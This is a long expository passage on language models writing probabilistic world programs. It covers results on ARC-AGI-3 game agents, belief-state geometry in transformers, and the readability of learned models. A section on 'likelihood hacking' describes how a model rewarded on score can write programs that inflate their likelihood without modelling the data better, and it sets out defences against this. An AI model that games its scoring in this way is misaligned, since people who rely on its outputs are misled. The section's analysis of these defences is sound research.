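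Across the three experiments, the synthesised programs matched people's answers better overall than the same language model did when it answered the questions itself, either directly or after written reasoning. The programs' answer distributions were about as close to the participants' as those of two random halves of the participants were to each other. The advantage was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, a standard example in published research that the language model may have seen in training. For biathlon, the methods matched people's answers about equally well.

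The language model on its own often gave too much weight to surprising results. In one biathlon story, a pair of athletes beat teams that included a certain rival in four rounds out of five. The model tended to predict that the rival would win the next round, which is a poor inference. Suppose the better side wins each round with probability 0.8, and either side is equally likely to be better. The four wins then give odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1 that the pair is better, and the loss divides those odds by four, leaving 64 to 1.

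The programs had the largest advantage in the third experiment, which added new facts. For the energy drink, the system wrote a function that multiplies pulling strength by 1.3. For the injury, it wrote one that gives each athlete a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and multiplies strength by 0.7 afterwards. Wong and colleagues had no hand-written program for comparison here, because the ones they wrote for the first two experiments didn't model drinks or injuries.

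These results are promising, but the third experiment was only partly open-ended. The commentators wrote 81 comments, but the stories used only nine, each about one athlete and one event or trait. Comments about general conditions such as rain were left out. The system recombined familiar pieces of code well but had trouble inventing new ones. For example, it couldn't handle injuries that affect only later matches until Wong and colleagues gave it sample code for "before" and "after".

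The programs also varied less than people's ideas did. The system's average answers hardly changed between the detailed and brief descriptions (R² was between 0.76 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), while people's answers about canoe racing changed much more. The language model dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to be better both at answering directly and at writing the programs, so the size of the gap today is unclear.

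### Adding birds to the radar

A radar model with no birds in it can't infer a flock, but a system that writes a new program for each situation can do so by including a type for birds, a distribution over flock sizes and a rule for how birds move. It doesn't need a list of every possible type in advance because the language model can draw on its training data instead.

This differs from conditioning on an unknown type. A full Bayesian treatment would start with a distribution over programs and compare how well each explains the blips. The Model Synthesis Architecture picks one program per simulated participant and checks only that the finished program runs and returns answers. If someone mentions birds, the language model will probably include them. If nobody does, it may write a program with only aircraft, and no later stage checks how well that program explains the blips.

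Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in the third experiment because the added facts were often rare events, and rejection sampling is slow when the evidence is improbable.

### Learning rules from play

Other systems write a program and then test it against experience. *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) has a language model write a Python program that predicts the next state of a game and the reward for each action. When a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the code. The system plans its moves by running the program. It needs the state described in symbols, such as "the key is at (2, 3)", so someone has to decide in advance what kinds of object there are.

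One large program is awkward to revise, because a fix for one rule can break another. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025) use many small programs instead, each of which describes one regularity and gives a probability for every possible next observation. "PoE" stands for product of experts, because the system multiplies the predictions together:

P(next | past) ∝ P₁(next | past)^w₁ × P₂(next | past)^w₂ × …

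The symbol ∝ means we rescale the products so they sum to one. The weights w, which the system fits to observed play, determine how much each small program counts.

Suppose one program predicts that a moving ball will continue with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1. Another predicts that a ball next to a wall will continue with probability 0.05 and stop with probability 0.95. With both weights equal to 1, the products are 0.045 for continuing and 0.095 for stopping, so the ball stops with probability 68%. Raising the second program's weight to 2 increases that probability to 98%. The language model can therefore add a rule about walls without editing the rule about motion.

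Multiplication, like Markov logic, has the drawback of counting overlapping rules as separate evidence. If the language model writes the motion rule twice, the probability that a ball in open space continues rises from 90% to 99%. Fitting can correct this by giving each copy a weight of one half, but only if the data include enough balls in open space.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the second of which has an explorer who must avoid enemies and collect keys. The method learned models from a small amount of play, and a planner could use them, including on altered levels. The games are effectively partly random for the system, so the small programs have to give probabilities instead of single predictions.

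OneLife, by Khan and colleagues, learns from a single episode in which the agent is given no goal. It writes laws with a precondition and an effect, such as "if a zombie is next to the player, it may attack". A law affects a prediction only when its precondition holds, much like the conditional arrows in BLOG's networks. OneLife did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios in a version of Crafter, a survival game with mining, crafting and monsters. Like WorldCoder, it receives the state as symbols rather than as an image. One law can apply to any number of zombies, but the system doesn't have to discover that zombies are a kind of thing.

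### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle benchmark released in March 2026, removes that help. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what the goal is. Each game has several levels, which usually add new mechanics. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

Players score higher when they need fewer actions. If people need h actions for a level and the system needs a, the level is worth 100 × (h/a)², up to 115. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 on that level. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100.

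Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, extend WorldCoder to these games. Their system keeps notes in English about its guesses, a Python program that predicts and plans, and a record of what each action did to each type of object. The games are deterministic, so if clicking a tile sometimes changes its neighbour and sometimes doesn't, the system has probably missed a relevant property of the tile. The record directs exploration to such cases with a simple score:

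1 − (times the most common result occurred) / (1 + times tried)

An action the system has never tried scores 1. An action tried four times scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 if the result was always the same, and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 if two results each occurred twice. The system therefore prefers untried actions, then actions with inconsistent results.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them. Without the record, it scored 58.2 and completed 12. The difference came mostly from how many effects each version observed. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both versions captured nearly all the effects they observed in their programs (99.9% and 96.4%), so for this model, discovering effects was harder than writing correct code for them.

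Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the program in one complicated game. Requiring the system to put the rules for each type of object inside that type's own code gave the worst predictions on unseen moves. Many effects involved several objects and didn't belong to any single type. The better programs stored each object's state separately but worked out interactions in shared code. So templates for kinds of thing are useful for storing properties, but strictly dividing the rules by kind can make interactions hard to describe.

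In a comparison on simpler grid worlds, with the same language model in both systems, OPINE-World solved all six types of room and WorldCoder solved four. On a task that required unlocking a door and picking something up, WorldCoder's planner found no plan within 24 hours of computing time.

### An accurate simulator of the wrong goal

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the language model decide whether a world program is worth writing. A Tycho program has four functions, which set up a level, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and determine whether the player has won or lost. The program can store the state in any form, such as a list of objects or a map of rooms. The system tests the program by replaying recorded moves and can then use it to search for a route to the goal.

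Lehmann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 once on the public games under each of four arrangements. The last column gives how often the current program correctly predicted the cells it made a claim about on the next move:

| Who writes the program | Score | Games completed | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | 19 | – |
| The player, if it wants to | 85.4 | 19 | 13.9 |
| A separate builder, when the player asks | 88.5 | 21 | 16.2 |
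| A separate builder, automatically after errors | 83.1 | 18 | 88.1 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but not the best play. A player can have an accurate model of how the world changes and still not know which state counts as winning. In one game, the builder worked out the mechanics of a gripper that moves blocks, and its program reproduced the recorded moves, but the builder didn't know the goal. It guessed several goals from pictures at the edge of the screen, found plans that reached them in the simulator, and carried them out. After 314 actions it had not completed a level.

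A program can also help expose a wrong assumption. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program in which every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable in the program found no solution. The model's next hypothesis was that a piston extends away from the surface that supports it, so one on the floor would push upwards. The first move of the new plan also tested part of this hypothesis. The plan worked, and the model finished the level in 45 actions, compared with 132 for people.

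These programs are not probabilistic, which limits how they handle uncertainty. One game has a 64-cell bar that shows how much of a hidden budget of M moves is left. After n moves, the number of lit cells is 64 × (M − n)/M, rounded. If 63 cells are lit after one move, M could be anything from 43 to 127. If 61 are then lit after the second, M is between 43 and 51. A probabilistic program would assign a probability to each of those nine values. Tycho can note the alternatives, but it plans with only one of them, so it could run out of moves if it picks 51 and the true budget is 43.

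### Does the program or the language model deserve the credit?

Courtis and colleagues compare OPINE-World's score of 78.4 with 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The gap is a misleading measure of what the world program contributes. The 1.5 matches the model's result on a separate set of 55 semi-private games. On the public games, the model scored 4.8 with the benchmark's standard setup. Tycho reached 79.1 without a world program, although it used a higher reasoning setting than OPINE-World. Tycho's other tools, such as a searchable record of past moves, a workspace for notes and the ability to run Python, seem to account for most of the improvement.

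In July 2026, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this more directly. Every version of the agent could write and run code. One had to keep only a written description of the game. The others also had to maintain a world program, then to simplify it regularly as well, and finally to check it against every recorded move. The table gives their scores on the public games, with one run for each. ("xhigh" and "max" are settings for longer reasoning.)

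| Language model and setting | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

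GPT-5.5 did worse at both settings when it had to write a program that wasn't checked. The version with checks scored highest every time, but in the first four rows it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the text-only version. It also included ready-made templates and testing tools, so we can't attribute its lead to the checks alone. The average score in those four rows was 38 points higher with the strongest combination of language model and setting than with the weakest, while the gap between the best and worst version in any row was 5 to 14 points.

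With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the text-only agent completed all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than people. Rodionov concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't need an executable world model for these games. The result shows that it didn't need to maintain a simulator, but code may still have been useful to it, since it could write short scripts and throw them away.

The design of the system around the language model still mattered for the older models. With GPT-5.5 at the "high" setting, OPINE-World scored 84.3 and Rodionov's best version scored 65.6. The two systems had different limits on the number of actions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but OPINE-World's guided exploration is a plausible reason for much of the gap.

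By November 2026, scores on the public games no longer distinguished these designs. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), running each arrangement three times. All sixteen combinations of model and arrangement averaged at least 98.7, including those without a world program, but they still differed in how many actions they used. With a separate builder, the two GPT models used 4% to 6% fewer actions than without a program. The Claude models almost never had a program built when it was optional, but when the system built one automatically, Fable 5.2 used about 14% fewer actions and Opus 5.5 about 6% fewer. Automatic building cost roughly three to seven times as much as playing without a program.

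The semi-private games are a better test, because developers can't tune their systems on them. At the benchmark's release, the best language model scored 0.5% on them. On November 22, 2026, the highest verified score with the standard setup was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a second official setup, which lets a model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and shortens long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.95% with the second. Neither setup includes Tycho's tools for building and testing a world program, so keeping its earlier reasoning seems to have been enough for GPT-6 Astra.

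Explicit programs thus helped weaker models complete games and now mainly save strong models a few moves. Harder games could change that. Mistakes in these games do little harm, and the rules are exact. A program that lets an agent rehearse might be much more useful where a wrong action has serious consequences. But text-only agents also succeed, so good play in an unfamiliar world is not evidence that an agent has written down a model of it.

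### High scores without better models

The usual score for a probabilistic program is the probability it gives to the observed data. If a language model learns to write whatever scores best, it can produce programs that get a high score without modelling the data any better. This is called likelihood hacking.

Suppose the data are ten coin flips with eight heads, in a particular order. A program for a fair coin gives them probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. A program for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time scores higher because it fits the data better, giving them probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If we add a line to the fair-coin program that multiplies the weight of every run by 1,000, its score rises to 0.98, but its predictions don't change, because the factor cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

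Many probabilistic languages allow such a line because modellers have good reasons to adjust weights directly. A program can also get the same effect in other ways. One that conditions on only the first two flips scores 1/4. With real-valued data, a program can read each measurement and then "observe" it from a very narrow bell curve centred on that measurement. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.001, every data point multiplies the score by about 399.

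In all these cases, the program's scores for the possible datasets no longer sum to one. For the fair coin with the extra line, the scores of the 1,024 possible sequences sum to 1,000. When there are few possible datasets, a computer can detect the problem by adding up the scores, but this is impossible for most real data.

The more general defence is to restrict the language. A program must score every data point exactly once, from a proper probability distribution, and can't use a data point before scoring it or adjust weights in any other way. The total is then guaranteed to be one. The computer can check the program's text against these rules before running it. Like the type systems that guarantee halting, these rules also exclude some good programs.

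This restriction doesn't prevent overfitting. A program that always outputs the ten observed flips in order gives them probability one and every other sequence zero, so its scores sum to one as they should. But it will still fail on the next ten flips. Ruling it out takes new data or a prior that makes long, specific programs improbable.

The game-playing systems need similar precautions. A Tycho program may leave cells of the grid blank if it can't predict them, and a prediction counts as correct if every cell it fills in is right. A program that filled in one easy cell out of 4,096 would pass almost every time, so Tycho also measures how much of the grid each program predicts. Rodionov's agents could override details they couldn't explain, but the checker reported every override as a warning. Neither precaution tests whether the program will be right about a move nobody has tried.

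## Where does the analogy between programs and learned models fail?

A world model that a language model writes in Python is a program, but calling the inside of a trained network a probabilistic program is only an analogy. One objection to the analogy is that it can never be wrong. Languages like Church can express any computable probability distribution, so they can express whatever a network does. A language model already counts as a probabilistic program, because its code calculates a probability for each possible next word, draws one at random and repeats. Its trace is the list of words drawn. This description fits an untrained model, whose output is gibberish, equally well.

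Hidden Markov models, which produce symbols as they move between hidden states, have the same problem. With infinitely many states, they can generate any kind of sequence. For example, they can generate nested brackets of one type by using one state for each depth. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) restricts its theory to models of finite size because the theory would otherwise be trivial.

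The analogy is more informative when it specifies a structure that some programs have and others with the same output lack. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested such a claim in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five small random processes side by side and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. One program for such data has five parts, each tracking one process, while another has a single table covering every combination of hidden states. Summarising what one process's past reveals about its future takes two numbers, so five separate summaries take 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, while a joint summary takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

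Both programs would predict equally well, but the transformers' activity settled into about ten dimensions, even when the networks had room for all 242. In another experiment, the processes depended slightly on each other, so separate parts could no longer give the best predictions. The networks still began with separate parts and gradually added dimensions.

This claim about structure could have turned out to be false, so the analogy has some content. The claim is still modest, because the number of processes was always five, and separate parts don't show whether a network reuses one rule for all processes of the same type, as a program with templates would.

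### Three states to generate, seven to predict

Training rewards a network for predicting data, and a good predictor need not contain the process that generated the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the difference with a source that repeats three steps forever. It produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Generating the sequence takes three hidden states, one per step. But someone who starts reading in the middle has to work out which step comes next:

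| Digits seen | Next step is the fixed 0 | Next step is the fixed 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given what the reader has seen. This source has seven belief states, so predicting it takes more states than generating it. Three rows give the same chance that the next digit is 1 but different chances for the digit after that. That second digit is certainly 0 after "0, 1", but it is 1 with probability 3/4 after "1, 0". A predictor that merged these rows would still give the right probabilities for the next digit, but not for the one after it.

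A belief about which of three hidden states a source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For some sources, these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such a source and found the fractal in a two-dimensional slice of its 64-dimensional activity. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the pattern collapsed. They also used a source with 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

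Those sources had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the network used the pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this work to six open language models. Each model read 20,000 symbols from 40 sources, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and when the researchers replaced one belief with another inside a model, its predictions shifted to match. But the main model's predictions were typically only about as accurate as those of a method that looks at just the last three to five symbols.

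The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such patterns in a pretrained language model. Only one candidate was supported by both prediction and intervention.

Inference in a probabilistic program would compute belief states. Finding them in a network is therefore good evidence that the network does something like conditioning, but weak evidence that it contains the program's lines.

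### The smallest model of a world

A predictor can also be far simpler than the world it predicts. Suppose a dealer turns over a shuffled deck one card at a time, and an observer sees only whether each card is red or black. The natural generative model draws one of 52! orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. But a perfect predictor could store only the number of red cards left and the number of black cards left, without representing individual cards. Those two counts have 27 × 27 = 729 possible combinations.

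Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, looked for the limit of such simplification, which is the smallest simulated world that an AI agent could not distinguish from the full one, whatever it did. For models whose state contains only what the past reveals, they proved that merging all states that give the same predictions for every future course of action always produces the same minimal model. Simplifying a model whose state contains more than the past reveals, such as the order of the cards, can lead to different minimal models.

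The same differences between histories must affect the predictions of every perfect predictor of a given world, even if the predictors represent that world as containing different things. This partly answers the objection. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning and other fields also arrived at the idea of defining a state by what it predicts.

Different networks can solve the same task with different internal representations. Riechers and colleagues found the same geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks. But in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers trained on random walks represented the grid with a simple set of coordinates, while recurrent networks of similar size solved the task without such coordinates.

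The smallest model may not even be one that a probabilistic program could run. Suppose a box announces how it has set two lamps, lets an agent check one of them, and then resets. The four settings all give different predictions, so we can't merge any of them. But if we allow negative weights, we can write

both on = (only left on) + (only right on) − (both off)

The left lamp is then on with probability 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the right lamp with probability 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, as they should be. The model now needs three states instead of four. However, nobody can sample from it, because no state can occur with probability −1. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the most compact models are opaque.

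Trained networks seem to use related shortcuts. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on one source that a single unit of quantum memory can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but their activity matched the compact quantum description. The analogy fails here because a network can track a source without assigning probabilities to a list of possible worlds. So far, researchers have shown this only for small artificial sources.

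### Accurate predictors with strange maps

Next-step accuracy is a poor test of whether a network has a model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

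They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, the model should find the continuations that are legal after one but not the other (distinction). They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The scores are percentages:

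| Routes in training | Next turn legal | Location decodable | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

Vafa and colleagues tested the networks with detours. When they replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the network trained on shortest paths produced a valid route only 6% of the time. The network trained on random walks still performed well under that test, but its share of valid routes fell to 51% when they replaced three turns in four. A map reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the real map.

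For the network trained on random walks, that conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map in the network's internal activity. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they activated the representation of one intersection and fed in a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets. The network makes errors because it stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its activity, and on long, unusual rides the signal for the true position weakens until the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the network had correctly located the taxi at the end of both.

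Failing these tests therefore shows that something is wrong, but not that the map is missing. The tests assume a world with finitely many states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a simpler criterion, which is that the model must always choose a legal move. This criterion also applies to worlds that require a stack.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to output the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r². When they fitted formulas to its answers for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. They found a similar problem in networks trained on the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to output the board,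 these networks often got squares wrong, but the boards they output still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the planetary failure to the input format, which turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 symbols with no built-in order. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. What the network learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. When it could see only the most recent positions, it represented forces, as in Newton's method:

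next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

An ellipse predicts an undisturbed orbit very well, but it can't be used to work out what happens if a passing star pulls on the planet. Liu and colleagues show that training can lead a network to the process behind the data, but accuracy alone didn't favour that process. The restriction that did was easier to choose for people who already knew the law.

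### Where does the model end and inference begin?

A probabilistic program separates its description of the world from the inference method. We can use the seven-line urn program, unchanged, to infer the number of balls or the colour of one ball, either with MCMC or by listing every world. A network trained only to infer the number of balls might store just the results, such as the 37% probability of a single ball when the two colours match. If the colour readings improve from one error in five to one in ten, we can change the error rates in the program's last line, and that probability rises to 39%. A network that stores only the results has no error rates to change.

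People who use amortised inference accept the same kind of shortcut, but they keep the generative model and can check the network's estimates against it. An ordinary trained network may have no separate model to check against. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found belief states but acknowledged that they had not looked for a circuit that updates them.

The taxi network is the best evidence that the parts can be separated. It keeps a running estimate of its position, which it reads from its record of recent positions. The representation of the current intersection favours legal turns there, and a separate "compass" favours turns towards the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the network became much worse at reaching distant destinations. They could also change the taxi's position in the network's representation to an intersection next to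 its goal. For 99% of the intersections they could test, the next turn then reached the goal in at least one ride.

These interventions change where the taxi is or where it is heading. In a program, we could also close a street with one edit, and every route that used it would change. Finding a place in a network where one edit has a similar effect would be stronger evidence that the network contains a separate model.

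A language model that reads data from an unfamiliar source can't have that source's rules stored in its weights. In Balcells and colleagues' experiments, predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off, which suggests that the models first worked out the rules and then mainly tracked the hidden state. A probabilistic program that treats its own parameters as random choices also learns rules and tracks states in one computation, so combining them doesn't break the analogy. The analogy fails only if nobody can change the rules without retraining everything that depends on them.

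### How many clouds are there?

A radar program assumes that the sky contains aircraft, each separate from the others. Clouds, crowds and rivers don't divide so neatly into separate objects. Suppose the density of water in six neighbouring stretches of sky is 2, 5, 3, 4, 6 and 1. If a cloud is any unbroken stretch with a density above 1.5, there is one cloud. With a threshold of 3.5 there are two, and with 5.5 there is one again. We already know all the densities, so a probability distribution over the number of clouds would treat our choice of threshold as if it were uncertainty about the sky.

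A modeller can avoid this by generating the density at every point and then defining clouds with a function that takes the threshold as an input. Several definitions can then coexist in one program, though somebody still has to supply them. But the program loses the short rules that made objects useful, such as "a cloud drifts with the wind", unless it can also express them for the clouds it has defined.

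When a learner adds a property or relation that isn't in its data, logicians call this predicate invention. The program that sorted six people into two groups by who talks to whom did this in a small way, since "belongs to the first group" was a new property. But its programmer had decided in advance that any new property would be a class of people that affects who talks to whom, so the program could not have invented debt or friendship. Language models that write new variables into a program have a much wider choice, though they draw heavily on concepts people already have.

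Identity can be a matter of degree too. BLOG may give a probability of 0.7 that two blips come from the same aircraft, but in each possible world they either do or don't. If a cloud splits and 70% of its water goes east, the eastern part contains 70% of the old cloud. This 70% isn't a probability, because there is nothing further to find out. Ordinary identity also carries over from step to step, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C, whereas overlap can shrink with each step. A cloud that keeps 90% of its water each hour is nearly the same cloud from one hour to the next, but after ten hours only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original water is left. A program can store these shares as numbers, but it can't simply memoize "the cloud's" properties, because memoization depends on determining whether two requests concern the same thing.

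Networks have continuous activity and might handle such cases more naturally, but they also represent distinct things similarly. In the taxi network, the directions for a Manhattan intersection and its nearest neighbour are only 48° apart on average. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so confusing them often does no harm. The Othello networks likewise seem to group boards by their legal moves. These groups reflect what is useful for the next prediction and may not match the objects a programmer would choose.

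Dividing the world into independent parts is less arbitrary. If two aircraft fly independently, a model can track them separately without losing information, and the experiment with five merged processes suggests that transformers tend to learn such divisions. But in a dense crowd, where everyone's movements depend on their neighbours', any division into separate parts loses information.

### Readable structure and readable names

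Even if a learned model were a program, people might not be able to read it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued this in an online exchange with a probabilistic programming researcher. Byrnes accepted that a probabilistic model might match a neural network with fewer parts. But he thought a model good enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still have millions, billions or trillions of parts, and he expected nobody to understand it without a breakthrough in methods for interpreting models. He could not see why people in probabilistic programming thought otherwise.

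The researcher replied by distinguishing readable structure from readable names. If we rename `strength`, `effort` and `speed` in the canoe-race program to `f1`, `f2` and `f3`, we can still see that `f3` is the product of `f1` and `f2`, and that `f1` stays fixed from race to race while `f2` changes. The researcher argued that learned programs usually have readable structure because people design the space that the learner searches, as they did for the handwritten-character programs and the time-series formulas. People were also starting to use language models to make obscure code readable, and the same methods might work on the names in learned programs.

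Byrnes believed this about handwritten characters. He worried about a model of everything, which might be a billion times more complicated and would include the usual colour of tyres, social etiquette and hunches about which theorem to try. He asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on a great mathematician's intuitions. He also objected to the comparison with neural networks, because a program could be easier to read than a network and still be far too hard to read.

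The researcher's best counterexamples were large models that people already use: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of these, but people can still build, use and improve them. Byrnes had asked whether anything at the level of AGI would be readable, and he didn't think this answered his question.

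The game engine shows that a large model can be readable. Someone can study how it handles collisions without studying how it draws shadows. But it is readable because people divided up the work, chose the names and wrote documentation for each other. A learner rewarded only for accuracy or brevity has no such incentive to keep collisions and shadows separate, and the results on minimal models suggest that pressure for compactness can make models harder to read.

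Language models now give sensible names to the functions they write, but a sensible name can still be wrong. If a function called `strength` also depends on the weather, readers may trust the name and miss the error, whereas they would be less likely to miss it if the function were called `f1`. To check the names, researchers have to experiment on the code, much as they intervene on neural networks, although they can run a program one function at a time.
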